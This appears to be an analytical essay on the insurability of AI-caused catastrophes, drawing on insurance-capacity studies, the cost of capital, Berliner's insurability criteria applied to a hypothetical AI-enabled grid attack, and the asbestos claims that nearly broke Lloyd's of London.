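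To find out how close the industry came to the ideal, the researchers used the accounts that American insurers filed from 1983 to 1997. For each insurer, they estimated how much its losses varied from year to year and how closely those losses followed the industry's total. They then assumed that losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculated how much each insurer would owe and could pay after a catastrophe of a given size. Dionne and Desjardins (2022) explain the method in *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses*.

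One study found that insurers in 1997 could have paid about 93 percent of a $100 billion loss and 79 percent of a $200 billion loss. If companies in the same corporate group had supported one another, the figures would have risen to 96 and 84 percent. Even the $100 billion loss would have bankrupted 136 companies, or 30 if each group counts as one company.

The industry is now much stronger. Desjardins and Dionne (2025), in *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses*, repeated the calculation with accounts up to 2023. Insurers could pay 99.8 percent of a $100 billion loss, 98.2 percent of a $200 billion loss and 86.5 percent of a $600 billion loss, which would leave policyholders about $81 billion short. As the disaster grows, insurers pay less of each additional dollar, because more of them have already gone bankrupt. They would pay about $97 billion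 of the increase from a $100 billion loss to a $200 billion one, but only about $71 billion of the increase from $500 billion to $600 billion.

For an $800 billion loss, the largest it covers, the paper gives 74 percent in one place and 79 percent in another. Insurers wouldn't share a $1 trillion loss perfectly, but even if they did, it would take more than three-quarters of today's surplus.

A group of large insurers reached a similarly hopeful conclusion about a smaller loss. Hook's *A series of catastrophic events* describes their rehearsal of a crisis with about $200 billion of insured losses, which would have been the highest in history at the time. It combined a cyberattack that cut off power to 93 million Americans with a hurricane in Miami, a stock market crash and the failure of a major reinsurer. The insurers concluded that they had enough cash to cope. But they were assessing themselves,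 and an insurer can have enough cash for this month's claims without having enough assets to pay them all.

These results are good evidence that a $100 billion disaster wouldn't exhaust the industry's capital, but they are weaker evidence when the disaster is caused by AI. The estimates assume that a catastrophe spreads across insurers much as past losses from risks such as storms and car accidents did. Losses from an AI disaster might fall mainly on the insurers that sell cyber and liability policies. If insurers with 5 percent of the industry's surplus owed the whole $100 billion, their surplus would cover about $65 billion of it.

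The calculation also assumes that insurers have already agreed to cover the loss, so it measures only whether they could pay. It leaves open whether they would sell the cover at all. Florida homeowners buy large amounts of hurricane cover, but nobody has bought $100 billion of cover against an AI disaster, and probably nobody could.

### Why cover runs out before capital does

Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover in total, and he takes this as the limit of what private insurers will sell. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars each, and some companies combine several. The limit describes today's market and might rise if someone offered to pay enough. But insurers already struggle to provide enough cover for the AI industry's buildings, which are a much more familiar risk than an AI catastrophe.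 *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of the largest data centre sites may be uninsured.

The ceiling applies to one company's cover, so it matters most when a court holds a single developer liable. A developer with $20 billion of cover could pass on a fifth of a $100 billion bill to its insurers, or a fiftieth of a $1 trillion bill. If the disaster harmed thousands of businesses that had their own insurance, their policies could together pay more than $20 billion. But those payments don't make the developer more careful unless the insurers can recover the money from it.

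Twenty billion dollars is only about 1.5 percent of American insurers' surplus. Insurers won't commit more partly because the surplus already backs their other policies. Trout estimates the combined limits of those policies from the $0.9 trillion in premiums that American property and casualty insurers collect. If customers pay 2 to 3 cents a year for each dollar of cover, the limits total $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or 23 to 35 times the current surplus.

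That is a rough calculation, and it conflicts with another remark by Trout, that the limits probably add up to no more than about ten times the surplus. For that to be true, customers would have to pay about 8 cents per dollar of cover. Under either estimate, insurers have promised far more than they own. This is normally safe because few houses burn down in any one year. But after paying out $1 trillion, American insurers would have about $300 billion left to back the same promises to everyone else. Many would have to stop selling policies, and homeowners with no connection to AI might be unable to insure their houses.

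Insurers also limit how much they will risk on any one customer. To give a single AI developer $100 billion of cover, every property and casualty insurer in the United States, including those that sell only car insurance, would have to commit nearly 8 percent of its surplus. An insurer that refused would lose only its share of the premium.

A high enough premium might persuade insurers to take the risk, but the cost of capital would make that premium far larger than the expected loss. Suppose insurers set aside $100 billion to cover an AI disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The insurers can earn the safe rate of interest by holding the money in government bonds, but their shareholders want an extra return for putting it at risk. If they want six percentage points more, the developer has to pay $6 billion a year for the use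 of their capital, which is 60 times the expected loss.

Six points is at the high end of a realistic range. Aon estimates that reinsurers' shareholders require a return of 8 to 10 percent (the cost of equity) and that reinsurers' investments yield just under 4 percent, a difference of roughly four to six points. At four points, the capital would still cost $4 billion a year.

The rarer a disaster is, the more the capital to cover it costs relative to the expected loss. If p is the yearly chance of the disaster and r is the extra return that shareholders want, the cost of capital is r/p times the expected loss. With r at 6 percent, that is 6 times the expected loss for a 1-in-100 disaster, 60 times for a 1-in-1,000 disaster and 600 times for a 1-in-10,000 disaster. If safer AI made a disaster less likely, the expected loss would therefore fall, but the cost of the capital would not.

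Insurers can lower the cost by using the same capital for several unrelated risks. If the $100 billion backed policies against ten independent disasters, all equally rare and equally large, each customer would pay $600 million a year instead of $6 billion. Two would strike in the same year only about once in 22,000 years. This is how insurers can promise much more than they own. But ten AI developers are not ten independent risks, because their systems may share the same weaknesses and criminals can attack several at once. An insurer would do better to combine AI risks with earthquakes and hurricanes. Even then, the larger the AI policy is relative to the rest of the insurer's business, the less sharing helps.

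The European capital rule described earlier would let an insurer sell the policy cheaply without setting aside the full amount, but then the developer's victims might not get paid.

The developer has little reason to pay $6 billion a year voluntarily. If it has more than $100 billion in the bank, as Anthropic does, it can bear the loss itself at an expected cost of $100 million a year. A government could make the insurance compulsory, which would reward the developer for better safeguards. If they halved the chance of disaster, the premium would fall by $50 million, which is what they are worth to the public. But the other $6 billion pays investors to keep $100 billion available, and insurers would still need that much, so very little of the premium would depend on how safe the AI was.

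For the $1 trillion disaster, the same calculation gives an expected loss of $1 billion and a capital cost of $60 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion.

### Whether more capital would help

Insurance capital can grow after a disaster because insurers raise their prices, and the prospect of higher profits attracts investors. Dionne and Desjardins note that reinsurers have far more capital than they had before Hurricane Andrew in 1992. According to Aon, global reinsurance capital fell from $675 billion in 2021 to $575 billion in 2022, a year when investments lost value, but recovered to $670 billion by the end of 2023.

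However, new capital mostly pays for the next disaster. Investors who want to profit from higher prices can start a new insurer or buy a new catastrophe bond, and they don't want to pay a bankrupt insurer's debts. Froot and O'Connell cite research by Anne Gron and Deborah Lucas, who found that insurers raise little money by selling securities after their net worth falls. Insurers usually rebuild their surplus from profits instead. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) attributes the 2025 increase in surplus to the year's income and to gains on investments that insurers had not yet sold. Rebuilding surplus this way takes years, and victims need their money sooner.

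Capital also hasn't grown much faster than the losses it has to cover. In the accounts that Desjardins and Dionne used, American insurers' capital rose from $373 billion in 1997 to $1.23 trillion in 2023, while their yearly losses rose from $210 billion to $633 billion. Both roughly tripled, so most of the new capital supports a larger amount of ordinary insurance.

Insurers don't need to own the capital themselves. The world's stock and bond markets are far larger than the insurance industry, and investors there could lose $100 billion without great trouble. Catastrophe bonds already let them take on insurance risks, and Aon reports that this market is growing quickly. But the average bond sold in the first half of 2026 was for $285 million. Covering a $100 billion AI disaster would take about 350 bonds of that size, and all outstanding catastrophe bonds total only two-thirds of that amount.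 Investors would also demand an extra return for taking the risk. More competition among them might reduce it from six percentage points to three, which would halve the cost of capital in the example to $3 billion a year, still 30 times the expected loss.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about smaller losses, and forecast AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030. To offer them, insurers would have to pool data, agree on standards, learn to test AI systems before insuring them, and work out how much they could lose if one widely used model failed. Until they can do this, the report advises them to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models, which would remove some of the largest potential claims.

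The forecast is plausible, since the industry already sells policies of that size to airlines and nuclear operators. But it assumes that competitors cooperate, and it comes from a group led by someone whose company would gain from a larger market. If it comes true, a developer with $5 billion of cover could pass on 5 percent of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, or 0.5 percent of a $1 trillion one. Trout and colleagues expect governments, rather than private insurers, to provide most of the money for societal-scale losses. They also propose that developers insure one another through a jointly owned company and that investors buy catastrophe bonds.

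## The Geneva Association's insurability test applied to AI catastrophes

Insurers sometimes refuse a risk they have the capital to cover because they can't estimate how likely the loss is or suspect that the customer is hiding something. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and concluded that AI clearly fails three. The Association considered business risks, such as chatbots that invent facts. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid would fail more, and better information would fix only some of those failures.

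### Berliner's nine criteria

Five of the criteria are actuarial, meaning they concern whether an insurer can predict and survive the losses. Losses should happen at random and independently of one another, as when lightning strikes a house. The insurer must be able to survive the largest possible loss from one event, so a small insurer shouldn't cover every house in one town against fire. The average loss should be moderate, like a dented car rather than a sunken cruise ship. Losses should happen often enough for the insurer to estimate their probability, which is easy for car crashes and hard for meteorite strikes. And the customer shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does, or be able to take less care without the insurer noticing. A driver who hides earlier crashes pays too little, and one who stops locking the car makes theft more likely.

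Two criteria concern the market. The premium has to cover the insurer's costs and still be affordable, as Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) explain in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*. No one would buy flood insurance that cost half the value of their house every year. The coverage limit also has to be high enough to make the policy useful. Few people would want a policy that paid at most $10,000 if their house burned down.

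The last two criteria are societal. Insurance should be consistent with public policy, so insurers don't let people buy life insurance on strangers, because the buyers would then have a reason to want those strangers dead. Insurance also has to be legal, and a government might, for example, forbid insurers to pay drivers' speeding fines.

### How generative AI scored

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) marks each criterion green, yellow or red, where red means that generative AI violates the criterion under traditional insurance models. Maximum possible loss is red because faulty AI-written code could disrupt services across the economy, average loss because a single case of misinformation could be very expensive, and information asymmetry because insurers struggle to check how customers control their AI systems. Jia, Eling and Wang were less worried about loss frequency.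 Data are scarce now, but they expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate the odds.

CSIS relies on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. Its key judgments list loss frequency, instead of average loss, among the failed criteria, while a later section names the same three criteria as Jia and colleagues. CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, which cost 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This is better evidence that losses vary widely than that the average is high. The two cases also have little in common except that both involve AI.

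Jia and colleagues based the marks on a discussion of each criterion using insurance theory and practice. They did not estimate probabilities, and they call the result subjective and open to debate. The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people involved in buying insurance for companies in six countries, but the survey measured demand rather than insurability. More than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it.

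In the survey, companies that used AI more often, or had already suffered a severe AI failure, wanted insurance more. This fits insurers' fear that the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. But the survey doesn't show that those companies would hide anything from insurers, and an insurer could ask about past failures and charge more to companies that had them.

Ten years earlier, Eling had helped apply the same criteria to cyber risk, with different results. Biener and colleagues studied 994 losses from 1971 to 2009, with a median of $1.9 million and a maximum of $13 billion. They judged both the average and the maximum loss manageable, the maximum partly because insurers limit what they pay. The main obstacles they found were links between losses, a lack of data and information asymmetry. Insurers can also limit what they pay for AI losses, so the red mark for maximum loss depends partly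 on whether one counts the whole loss or only the insured part.

Scoring generative AI as a whole also hides large differences between its risks. In *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms*, Selby (2024) sorts these risks by the number and size of the claims and how closely the claims are linked. An insurer can easily cover a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong answer. But if an attack on a developer disabled the safeguards in every customer's copy of its model, it could produce hundreds of millions of claims, and Selby thinks the criteria may rule out cover for such an attack.

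### An AI-enabled attack on a power grid

Suppose criminals or a hostile government use an AI system to find flaws in the software that controls power stations, and cut off electricity to a large region for two weeks. Businesses lose sales, food spoils, and some people die because their heating or medical equipment stops working. Victims sue the power companies for poor security and the AI developer for failing to prevent the misuse.

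Biener and colleagues cite a 2014 World Economic Forum estimate that a breakdown of critical information infrastructure would cost about $250 billion after a few days. The figure gives a rough idea of the cost of a long blackout, which would stop many of the same businesses, though it isn't an estimate for a power grid. The table applies Berliner's criteria to a policy covering the developer's liability for a $250 billion attack.

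| Criterion | Does the attack meet it? | Main reason | Could data and audits help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | No | Intent: attackers choose when and where to strike | Very little |
| Maximum possible loss | No | Size: one event costs $250 billion | Very little |
| Average loss | No | Size: even a short regional blackout is expensive | Somewhat, if audits lead to faster repairs |
| Loss frequency | No | Ignorance: such attacks are too rare to count | Somewhat, through records of near misses |
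| Information asymmetry | No | Ignorance: the insurer can't see how well the safeguards work | A lot |
| Affordable premium | Doubtful | Ignorance of the odds, and the cost of holding capital | Somewhat |
| Useful limit | No | Size: OpenAI, for example, reportedly has only about $300 million of cover | Very little |
| Public policy | Yes | The policy compensates victims, not attackers | No need |
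| Legality | Probably | Ignorance: it is unclear when a developer is liable for misuse | No, courts or legislators have to decide |

Capping the payout wouldn't solve the problem of size. For a $250 billion loss, a policy that pays at most $1 billion meets the criterion for maximum loss but fails the one for a useful limit, because it leaves $249 billion uninsured.

Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers choose their targets. Suppose hackers attack one of ten equally vulnerable power companies each year, so each has a 10 percent chance of being hit. If nine improve their defences, the hackers will attack the tenth. An insurer that relied on past attacks would still charge that company for a 10 percent chance, although an attack is now almost certain. A hurricane, by contrast, is no more likely to hit a house because its neighbours have installed storm shutters. Selby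 gives this difference as one reason why cyber risk is harder to insure than the weather.

Loss frequency also deserves a red mark for this kind of disaster, because the attack is too rare for an insurer to learn its probability from experience. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even with a yearly chance of nearly 10 percent, there is a 5 percent chance of 30 years without an attack. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000, an insurer would need about 3,000 years without an attack, during which neither the grid nor the attackers' tools changed. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to collect data on everyday AI losses, which would help them price chatbot errors but be little help in pricing blackouts.

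### What data and audits could repair

Insurers could learn more by studying near misses. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the American system for reporting aviation safety problems. Suppose such records showed that hackers break into power companies' office networks 50 times a year and reach the control systems in one of those break-ins. If engineers estimate from exercises that one in 100 intruders who reach the controls could black out a region, the expected rate is one blackout per century. But a hostile government that has reached the controls might wait for a war before using them, and insurers could not predict when it will act from the number of past break-ins.

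Audits would do the most to reduce information asymmetry. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers make cover conditional on outside audits, incident reports and restrictions on how customers use the AI. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems, and argues that every other failure would then be easier to fix. That is true of the premium, because an insurer that trusts a developer's safeguards can charge less, but audits wouldn't make a $250 billion loss or a determined attacker easier to insure against.

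Insurers are a long way from having such checks. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market. The survey's organisers found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data. Insurers sometimes didn't know whether a customer used AI. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and insurers never built a reliable way to verify their customers' security. AI may be harder to verify because developers keep changing their models after an inspection and outsiders can modify openly released models.

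An audit also can't uncover what nobody knows. A developer may be unsure whether its model could help someone bring down a power grid. Even if the developer shares everything it knows, the insurer will be just as unsure.

Better information can even make insurance impossible. Suppose one of ten power companies has a hidden flaw that will cause a $100 million loss, but nobody knows which one. Each could pay $10 million for cover. Once an audit finds the flaw, the company that has it can't buy cover for less than $100 million, and the other nine don't need any. Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, calls this the Hirshleifer effect, after the economist who noticed that early information can prevent people from sharing a risk. The audit still helps safety, because the company can fix the flaw.

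### Insurance without a loss history

Insurers have often sold cover before they had any losses to study. Gollier gives the example of Ariane 5, a new European rocket that insurers covered without any data on it. Engineers could test its parts, and a failed launch would usually destroy only one rocket and its cargo. Similarly, Munich Re's experts examine an AI model before insuring it under an aiSure policy, and the price depends on the model's error rate. Nuclear plants and, after September 11, terrorism also lacked a useful loss history, but they are weaker precedents for private insurance because the American government agreed to bear part of the largest losses.

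A risk can also go uninsured when insurers have plenty of data on it. Gollier points out that nobody sells insurance against divorce, even though it is common enough for an insurer to predict how many customers would claim. Berliner's criteria can explain this case, since married people know far more about their marriages than an insurer does and have some control over whether those marriages end.

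Insurers usually charge more when they are unsure of the odds, a kind of uncertainty economists call "ambiguity". Besides the expected loss and running costs, a premium includes a margin for bad luck and another for the chance that the insurer has estimated the odds wrongly.

Gollier describes an experiment in which Laure Cabantous asked 78 French underwriters, who decide what an insurer covers and at what price, to price two risks. One had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a loss. The other had either a 0.1 or a 0.3 percent chance of causing the same loss, with each figure equally likely to be right. The expected loss was the same for both, but the underwriters added an average of 35 percent to it for the first risk and 78 percent for the second. For a $100 million loss, those margins give premiums of $270,000 and $356,000. The underwriters priced the second risk as though the higher figure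 had an 82 percent chance of being right, instead of 50 percent.

The extra charge was modest because the two figures were close together. Estimates of AI risk differ far more. Suppose an insurer is 99 percent sure that the yearly chance of a grid attack is 1 in 10,000, but sees a 1 percent chance that it is 1 in 50. The average is about 1 in 3,300, so $1 billion of cover has an expected cost of about $300,000 a year. An insurer that priced for the worst case would charge $20 million, 67 times as much.

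Ambiguity doesn't have to prevent a sale, because a customer who dislikes it as much as the insurer does will also pay more to be rid of it. Gollier concludes that ambiguity makes a risk uninsurable only if insurers dislike the ambiguity more than their customers do, and cites studies from 1993 in which many insurers disliked it strongly. One possible reason is that companies blame underwriters who charge too little when the claims arrive, but don't notice the profit lost when underwriters charge too much.

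Insurers could change how they reward underwriters, but that might not be enough to sell AI cover. Developers that can't pay for the harm they cause, or are overconfident about their systems, won't pay much extra to remove the uncertainty.

### Whether uninsurability is a matter of price

Gollier calls a risk uninsurable only when insurers and customers can't find a deal that benefits both under existing economic conditions. By this definition, an uninsurable risk can become insurable if a new law or new investors change the price.

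Jaffee and Russell make this argument about earthquakes, hurricanes and floods. They blame accounting rules, taxes and the threat of takeovers, none of which depends on how often disasters happen, for discouraging American insurers from holding enough cash. An insurer might want to save premiums for 30 years to pay for one earthquake. But if it has to report the money as profit in each year without an earthquake, it owes tax on it, and large cash reserves attract buyers who want to spend the money on something else.

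Prices for disaster cover also suggest that institutions matter. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) examines a catastrophe bond that the American insurer USAA arranged in 1997 to cover its hurricane losses. A modelling firm estimated that investors would lose an average of 0.63 percent of their money a year, but they received 5.76 percent on top of a standard interest rate, about nine times the expected loss. In theory, investors with many other assets should accept an extra return only a little above the expected loss, because hurricanes are almost unrelated to the stock market.

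A year earlier, a subsidiary of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had sold earthquake cover to a California state fund for more than six times the expected loss. Berkshire's stock market value rose by almost $300 million after it announced the deal, which suggests shareholders thought it had charged more than the risk was worth.

In a later version of the paper, Froot (2001) considered eight explanations for such prices and found two the most convincing: investors supply too little capital, and traditional reinsurers have the power to keep prices high. In *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (1999), Froot and O'Connell studied 25 years of contracts and concluded that prices rise after a disaster more because the disaster has used up reinsurers' capital than because people expect more disasters.

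These studies are good evidence that the price of hurricane cover depends on institutions as well as on the weather. The price of some AI cover probably depends on institutions too. More competition and better tax rules could make the capital behind it cheaper, although investors would want some extra return because a long blackout would also lower the value of their shares.

But USAA and its investors could use a hurricane model in their negotiations. If an insurer and a developer disagree widely about the odds of a grid attack, cheaper capital won't resolve the disagreement.

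Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, argued that insurers set the limits of insurability through their own business policy, so it isn't a fixed property of a risk. They can use spare capacity to cover new risks "on which no experience exists", provided they keep their chance of ruin below a level they have chosen. A large insurer can meet that condition while selling $1 billion of cover against a grid attack, even if it has no idea of the odds, because it knows the most it can lose. If it promised the full $250 billion, its survival would probably depend on odds that nobody can estimate.

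## Asbestos and the near-collapse of Lloyd's of London

Berliner's argument that insurers can cover unfamiliar risks works only if they know the most they can lose. In the mid-twentieth century, insurers sold asbestos manufacturers liability policies with yearly limits, and thought those limits capped their losses. But workers fell ill decades later, and American courts made insurers pay for the same disease under many years' policies. Insurers call this kind of risk long-tail liability, because claims can arrive years or decades after they sell the policy.

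Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in insulation, floor tiles and car brakes. Breathing the fibres can cause asbestosis, which scars the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. According to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the link with asbestosis was clear as early as 1900 and the link with mesothelioma by 1960. Yet American use of asbestos didn't peak until 1973. That year, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers for the first time. Lawyers in the early cases produced evidence that manufacturers had hidden the danger or could have foreseen it.

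### How old policies came to pay for asbestos disease

A general liability policy usually covered injuries that happened during the policy year, even if the victim sued much later. If a crate fell on a visitor in 1962, the 1962 policy paid. It is harder to say when a disease happened. Symptoms of asbestos disease take about 40 years to appear, according to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), so a shipyard worker might have breathed the dust from 1941 to 1950 and fallen ill in 1980.

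Federal appeals courts disagreed about which policies covered such a worker's claim, as the three rulings in the table show. The last column assumes that the manufacturer bought $1 million of cover every year and that many workers with the same history sued it.

| Ruling | When the injury happens | Policies that pay | Total cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980) | While the worker breathes the dust | 1941 to 1950 | $10 million |
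| *Keene* (1981) | From the first exposure until the disease appears | 1941 to 1980 | $40 million |
| *Eagle-Picher* (1982) | When a doctor could diagnose the disease | 1980 | $1 million |

The *Keene* ruling was the most expensive for insurers. It let the manufacturer choose any one of the 40 policies to pay a worker's claim, and another year's policy for the next worker. An insurer that had covered the company only in 1962 might owe the whole cost of a disease that had developed over four decades, although it could ask the other insurers to contribute. Many policies also paid the manufacturer's legal costs on top of the limit.

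Insurers made this worse by setting their reserves too low. A reserve is the amount an insurer sets aside for claims on policies it has already sold, and it counts as a liability. An insurer with $10 billion of assets and $7 billion of reserves therefore reports a surplus of $3 billion. If the claims eventually cost $11 billion, the insurer was insolvent all along, but its managers and regulators didn't know, so they let it keep selling policies.

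Insurance did little to protect the workers, who had already breathed in asbestos dust by the time insurers understood the risk. Insurers that didn't foresee the claims couldn't charge manufacturers for the danger, so a manufacturer that gave its workers masks saved nothing on its premium.

### What asbestos has cost

RAND estimated that about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations by the end of 2002. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Only $30 billion of this reached the claimants, and the rest went to legal fees and other costs on both sides. Insurers paid more than half of the $54 billion spent by 2000, with American insurers paying about $22 billion and foreign insurers $8 billion to $12 billion.

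Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the cost of asbestos. In 1982, respected analysts thought future costs could reach $38 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) cites estimates of $200 billion to $265 billion for the eventual total cost to all payers. In 2012, the rating agency AM Best raised its estimate of the insurance industry's share to $85 billion (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012). AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (December 2025) estimates that share at $100 billion.

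Insurers are still discovering new costs. Their asbestos losses rose 37 percent in 2024, to $1.5 billion. The insurer CNA had the largest underwriting loss in its industry in 2025, $815 million, which S&P Global (2026) attributes partly to old asbestos and pollution accounts.

But the payments came slowly. RAND estimates that defendants and insurers together spent about $0.5 billion in 1985, $2.9 billion in 1990, $6.3 billion in 2000 and $8.9 billion in 2002. If American insurers paid 40 percent of the 2002 total, which was their share of earlier spending, they paid about $3.6 billion that year. That is roughly 1 percent of the $373 billion of capital they had in 1997. They could pay it from profits on other policies, and most of them survived.

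The losses fell unevenly across insurers. Thirty insurance groups made 96 percent of the industry's asbestos and pollution payments in 2024, according to AM Best. Some of the heaviest losses fell on Lloyd's of London, which had covered American companies for decades.

### Unlimited liability at Lloyd's

Most of the capital at Lloyd's used to come from wealthy individuals, known as Names. They joined syndicates, groups that sold insurance through a professional underwriter and shared the profits. Unlike shareholders, Names had unlimited liability, so each had to pay a share of the syndicate's claims even if it took everything they owned.

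Each syndicate was formed to sell insurance for one year. After about three years, its members normally closed their accounts by paying the next year's members to take over any remaining claims. If the payment was too small, those members bore the loss. Suppose a syndicate received £10 million to take over old asbestos claims that eventually cost £50 million. A member with a 1 percent share would lose £400,000 on policies that might have been written before he or she was born.

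Eadie reported in the *Independent* that Lloyd's made a record profit of £649.5 million in 1986 and that its membership peaked at 32,433 two years later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lloyd's of London Reports $831.8 Million in Red Ink*, the results for 1988, published in 1991, showed Lloyd's first loss in 21 years. Lloyd's blamed asbestos and pollution claims, along with the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil rig. Syndicates had also reinsured one another against catastrophes, so the cost of a single disaster could pass round the market several times and end up with a few syndicates.

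Lloyd's lost about £8 billion from 1988 to 1992. By its rescue in 1996, losses since 1988 had passed £9 billion, according to Eisenhammer's *Equitas day*. That was about £265,000 for each of the 34,000 Names he counts in 1988. Some owed far more than the average and lost most of what they had. Only a little over 12,000 Names were still active, though many of the others had left without being ruined.

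Names sued Lloyd's and the agents who had managed their money. Lloyd's needed to end the lawsuits and attract new investors, who wouldn't join if they might have to pay for old losses. Its 1996 plan moved almost all liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a separate company, Equitas. FindLaw's *The Lloyd’s Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998) describes the aim as drawing a line under the past. But Equitas had limited assets, and about five years later it had to increase its asbestos reserves again. Insurance Times reported fears that the Names would have to make up a shortfall. That risk fell only after a Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary agreed to reinsure Equitas, in a deal that took effect in 2007.

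The near-collapse of Lloyd's suggests that unlimited liability would not ensure that companies can pay for the harm they cause. The Names had pledged everything they owned, but their wealth was finite, and many fought in court to keep it. They also had a strong financial reason to avoid bad risks, but this did little good because they left the decisions to underwriters and couldn't judge the old asbestos claims themselves.

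### What victims receive from bankrupt manufacturers

RAND counted at least 73 asbestos defendants that had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, and GAO put the total at about 100 in 2011. Many used a procedure that lets a company move its asbestos liabilities, along with money or shares, into a trust. Victims can then claim only from the trust, and the company can keep operating without facing the lawsuits. By 2011 there were 60 such trusts, which had received about $37 billion.

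An asbestos trust has to keep money for people who haven't fallen ill yet, so it sets a standard value for each disease and pays only a percentage of it. RAND's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts*, a 2010 study of the largest trusts, found that the median trust paid 25 percent, with a range from 1.1 to 100 percent. The median standard value of a mesothelioma claim was $126,000 before this reduction and $27,000 after it.

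Victims may still recover more than a quarter of their losses, because they can claim from several trusts and sue solvent companies. Nobody has good data on the total each victim recovers, since the trusts don't publish individual payments.

The founders of the first large trust badly misjudged future claims. Johns-Manville, the biggest American producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Its trust began with more than $3 billion and promised to pay claims in full. The founders expected 50,000 to 100,000 of them. The trust started paying in 1988, and within two years it had spent so much that a judge stopped all but the most urgent payments. When regular payments resumed in 1995, victims received 10 percent of the value of their claims.

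Other trusts have since cut their payments. Scarcella and Kelso found in *Dubious Distribution* that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 later paid an average of 60 percent of what they had paid that year. They wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that want fewer lawsuits, but the cuts are consistent with the trusts' earlier history.

Bankruptcies also shifted the cost to companies with weaker links to asbestos. As the manufacturers stopped paying, victims' lawyers demanded more from the remaining defendants and looked for new ones. A confidential study cited by RAND found that companies outside the traditional asbestos industries accounted for about 60 percent of spending by the late 1990s. RAND warns that this weakens deterrence, because executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they think it has little effect on whether they will have to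 pay.

### Claims-made policies and exclusions

Insurers couldn't rewrite the policies they had already sold, but in the mid-1980s they began to exclude asbestos, and most pollution, from new general liability policies. They also sold more claims-made policies, which cover only claims made against the policyholder during the policy year. These policies often exclude harm that happened before an agreed date.

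A claims-made policy lets an insurer close its books sooner. If a company injures someone in 2027 and the victim sues in 2035, an insurer that sold it a claims-made policy in 2027 owes nothing. The company's 2035 insurer pays instead, if it has one. That insurer can set its price using what insurers have learned in the meantime, but it may also refuse to cover the company once the danger is obvious, which leaves the uncertainty with the company and its victims.

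An insurer that expects the lawsuits to arrive after its policy ends has little reason to charge for the harm or inspect the company's safeguards, so the company has less reason to be careful. Claims-made policies would therefore probably not have protected workers from asbestos, even though they would have protected insurers from the later claims.

Policies for professional errors and cyber risks, including those that AI developers buy against faulty advice or code, are now normally claims-made. General liability insurers mostly kept the older form, which covers injuries that happen during the policy year, so they are the most likely to face AI claims on policies they sold long ago.

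### AI claims on policies that don't mention AI

Suppose a packaging company uses an AI system in 2026 to check whether a new plastic is safe, and the system misses a toxic ingredient. Customers use the plastic for ten years and fall ill in the 2040s. If courts follow *Keene*, the company might be able to claim on any general liability policy it bought from 2026 onwards, even if none of the policies mentions AI and no insurer charged for the risk.

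Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (June 2026) warns that AI risks are building up in liability policies. The title refers to insurers' discovery that they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies never designed to cover them. In 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses, and the changes took several years to spread through the market.

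AI may be harder to separate from other risks. The packaging company's mistake looks much like an ordinary design error, and it may be unclear whether the AI system or the engineer who relied on it was at fault. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, but Insurance Insider reports that falling prices make others reluctant to do so, presumably because customers could easily switch to a competitor.

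Even if these policies pay, the developer may end up paying nothing. According to Insurance Insider, the early court rulings have mostly held the businesses that use AI liable, rather than the developers that supply it. The packaging company's insurers would have to sue the developer to recover their money, and nearly twenty years later the developer might no longer exist.

It isn't clear that AI will cause much harm of this kind. Asbestos took decades to make people ill, while faults in an AI system often show up within days. The worst AI losses might come from sudden events, such as a blackout or an attack with a new virus. A blackout has a clear date, so courts would have less reason to make insurers pay for it under forty years of policies. But it could lead to claims on thousands of companies' policies in the same week.

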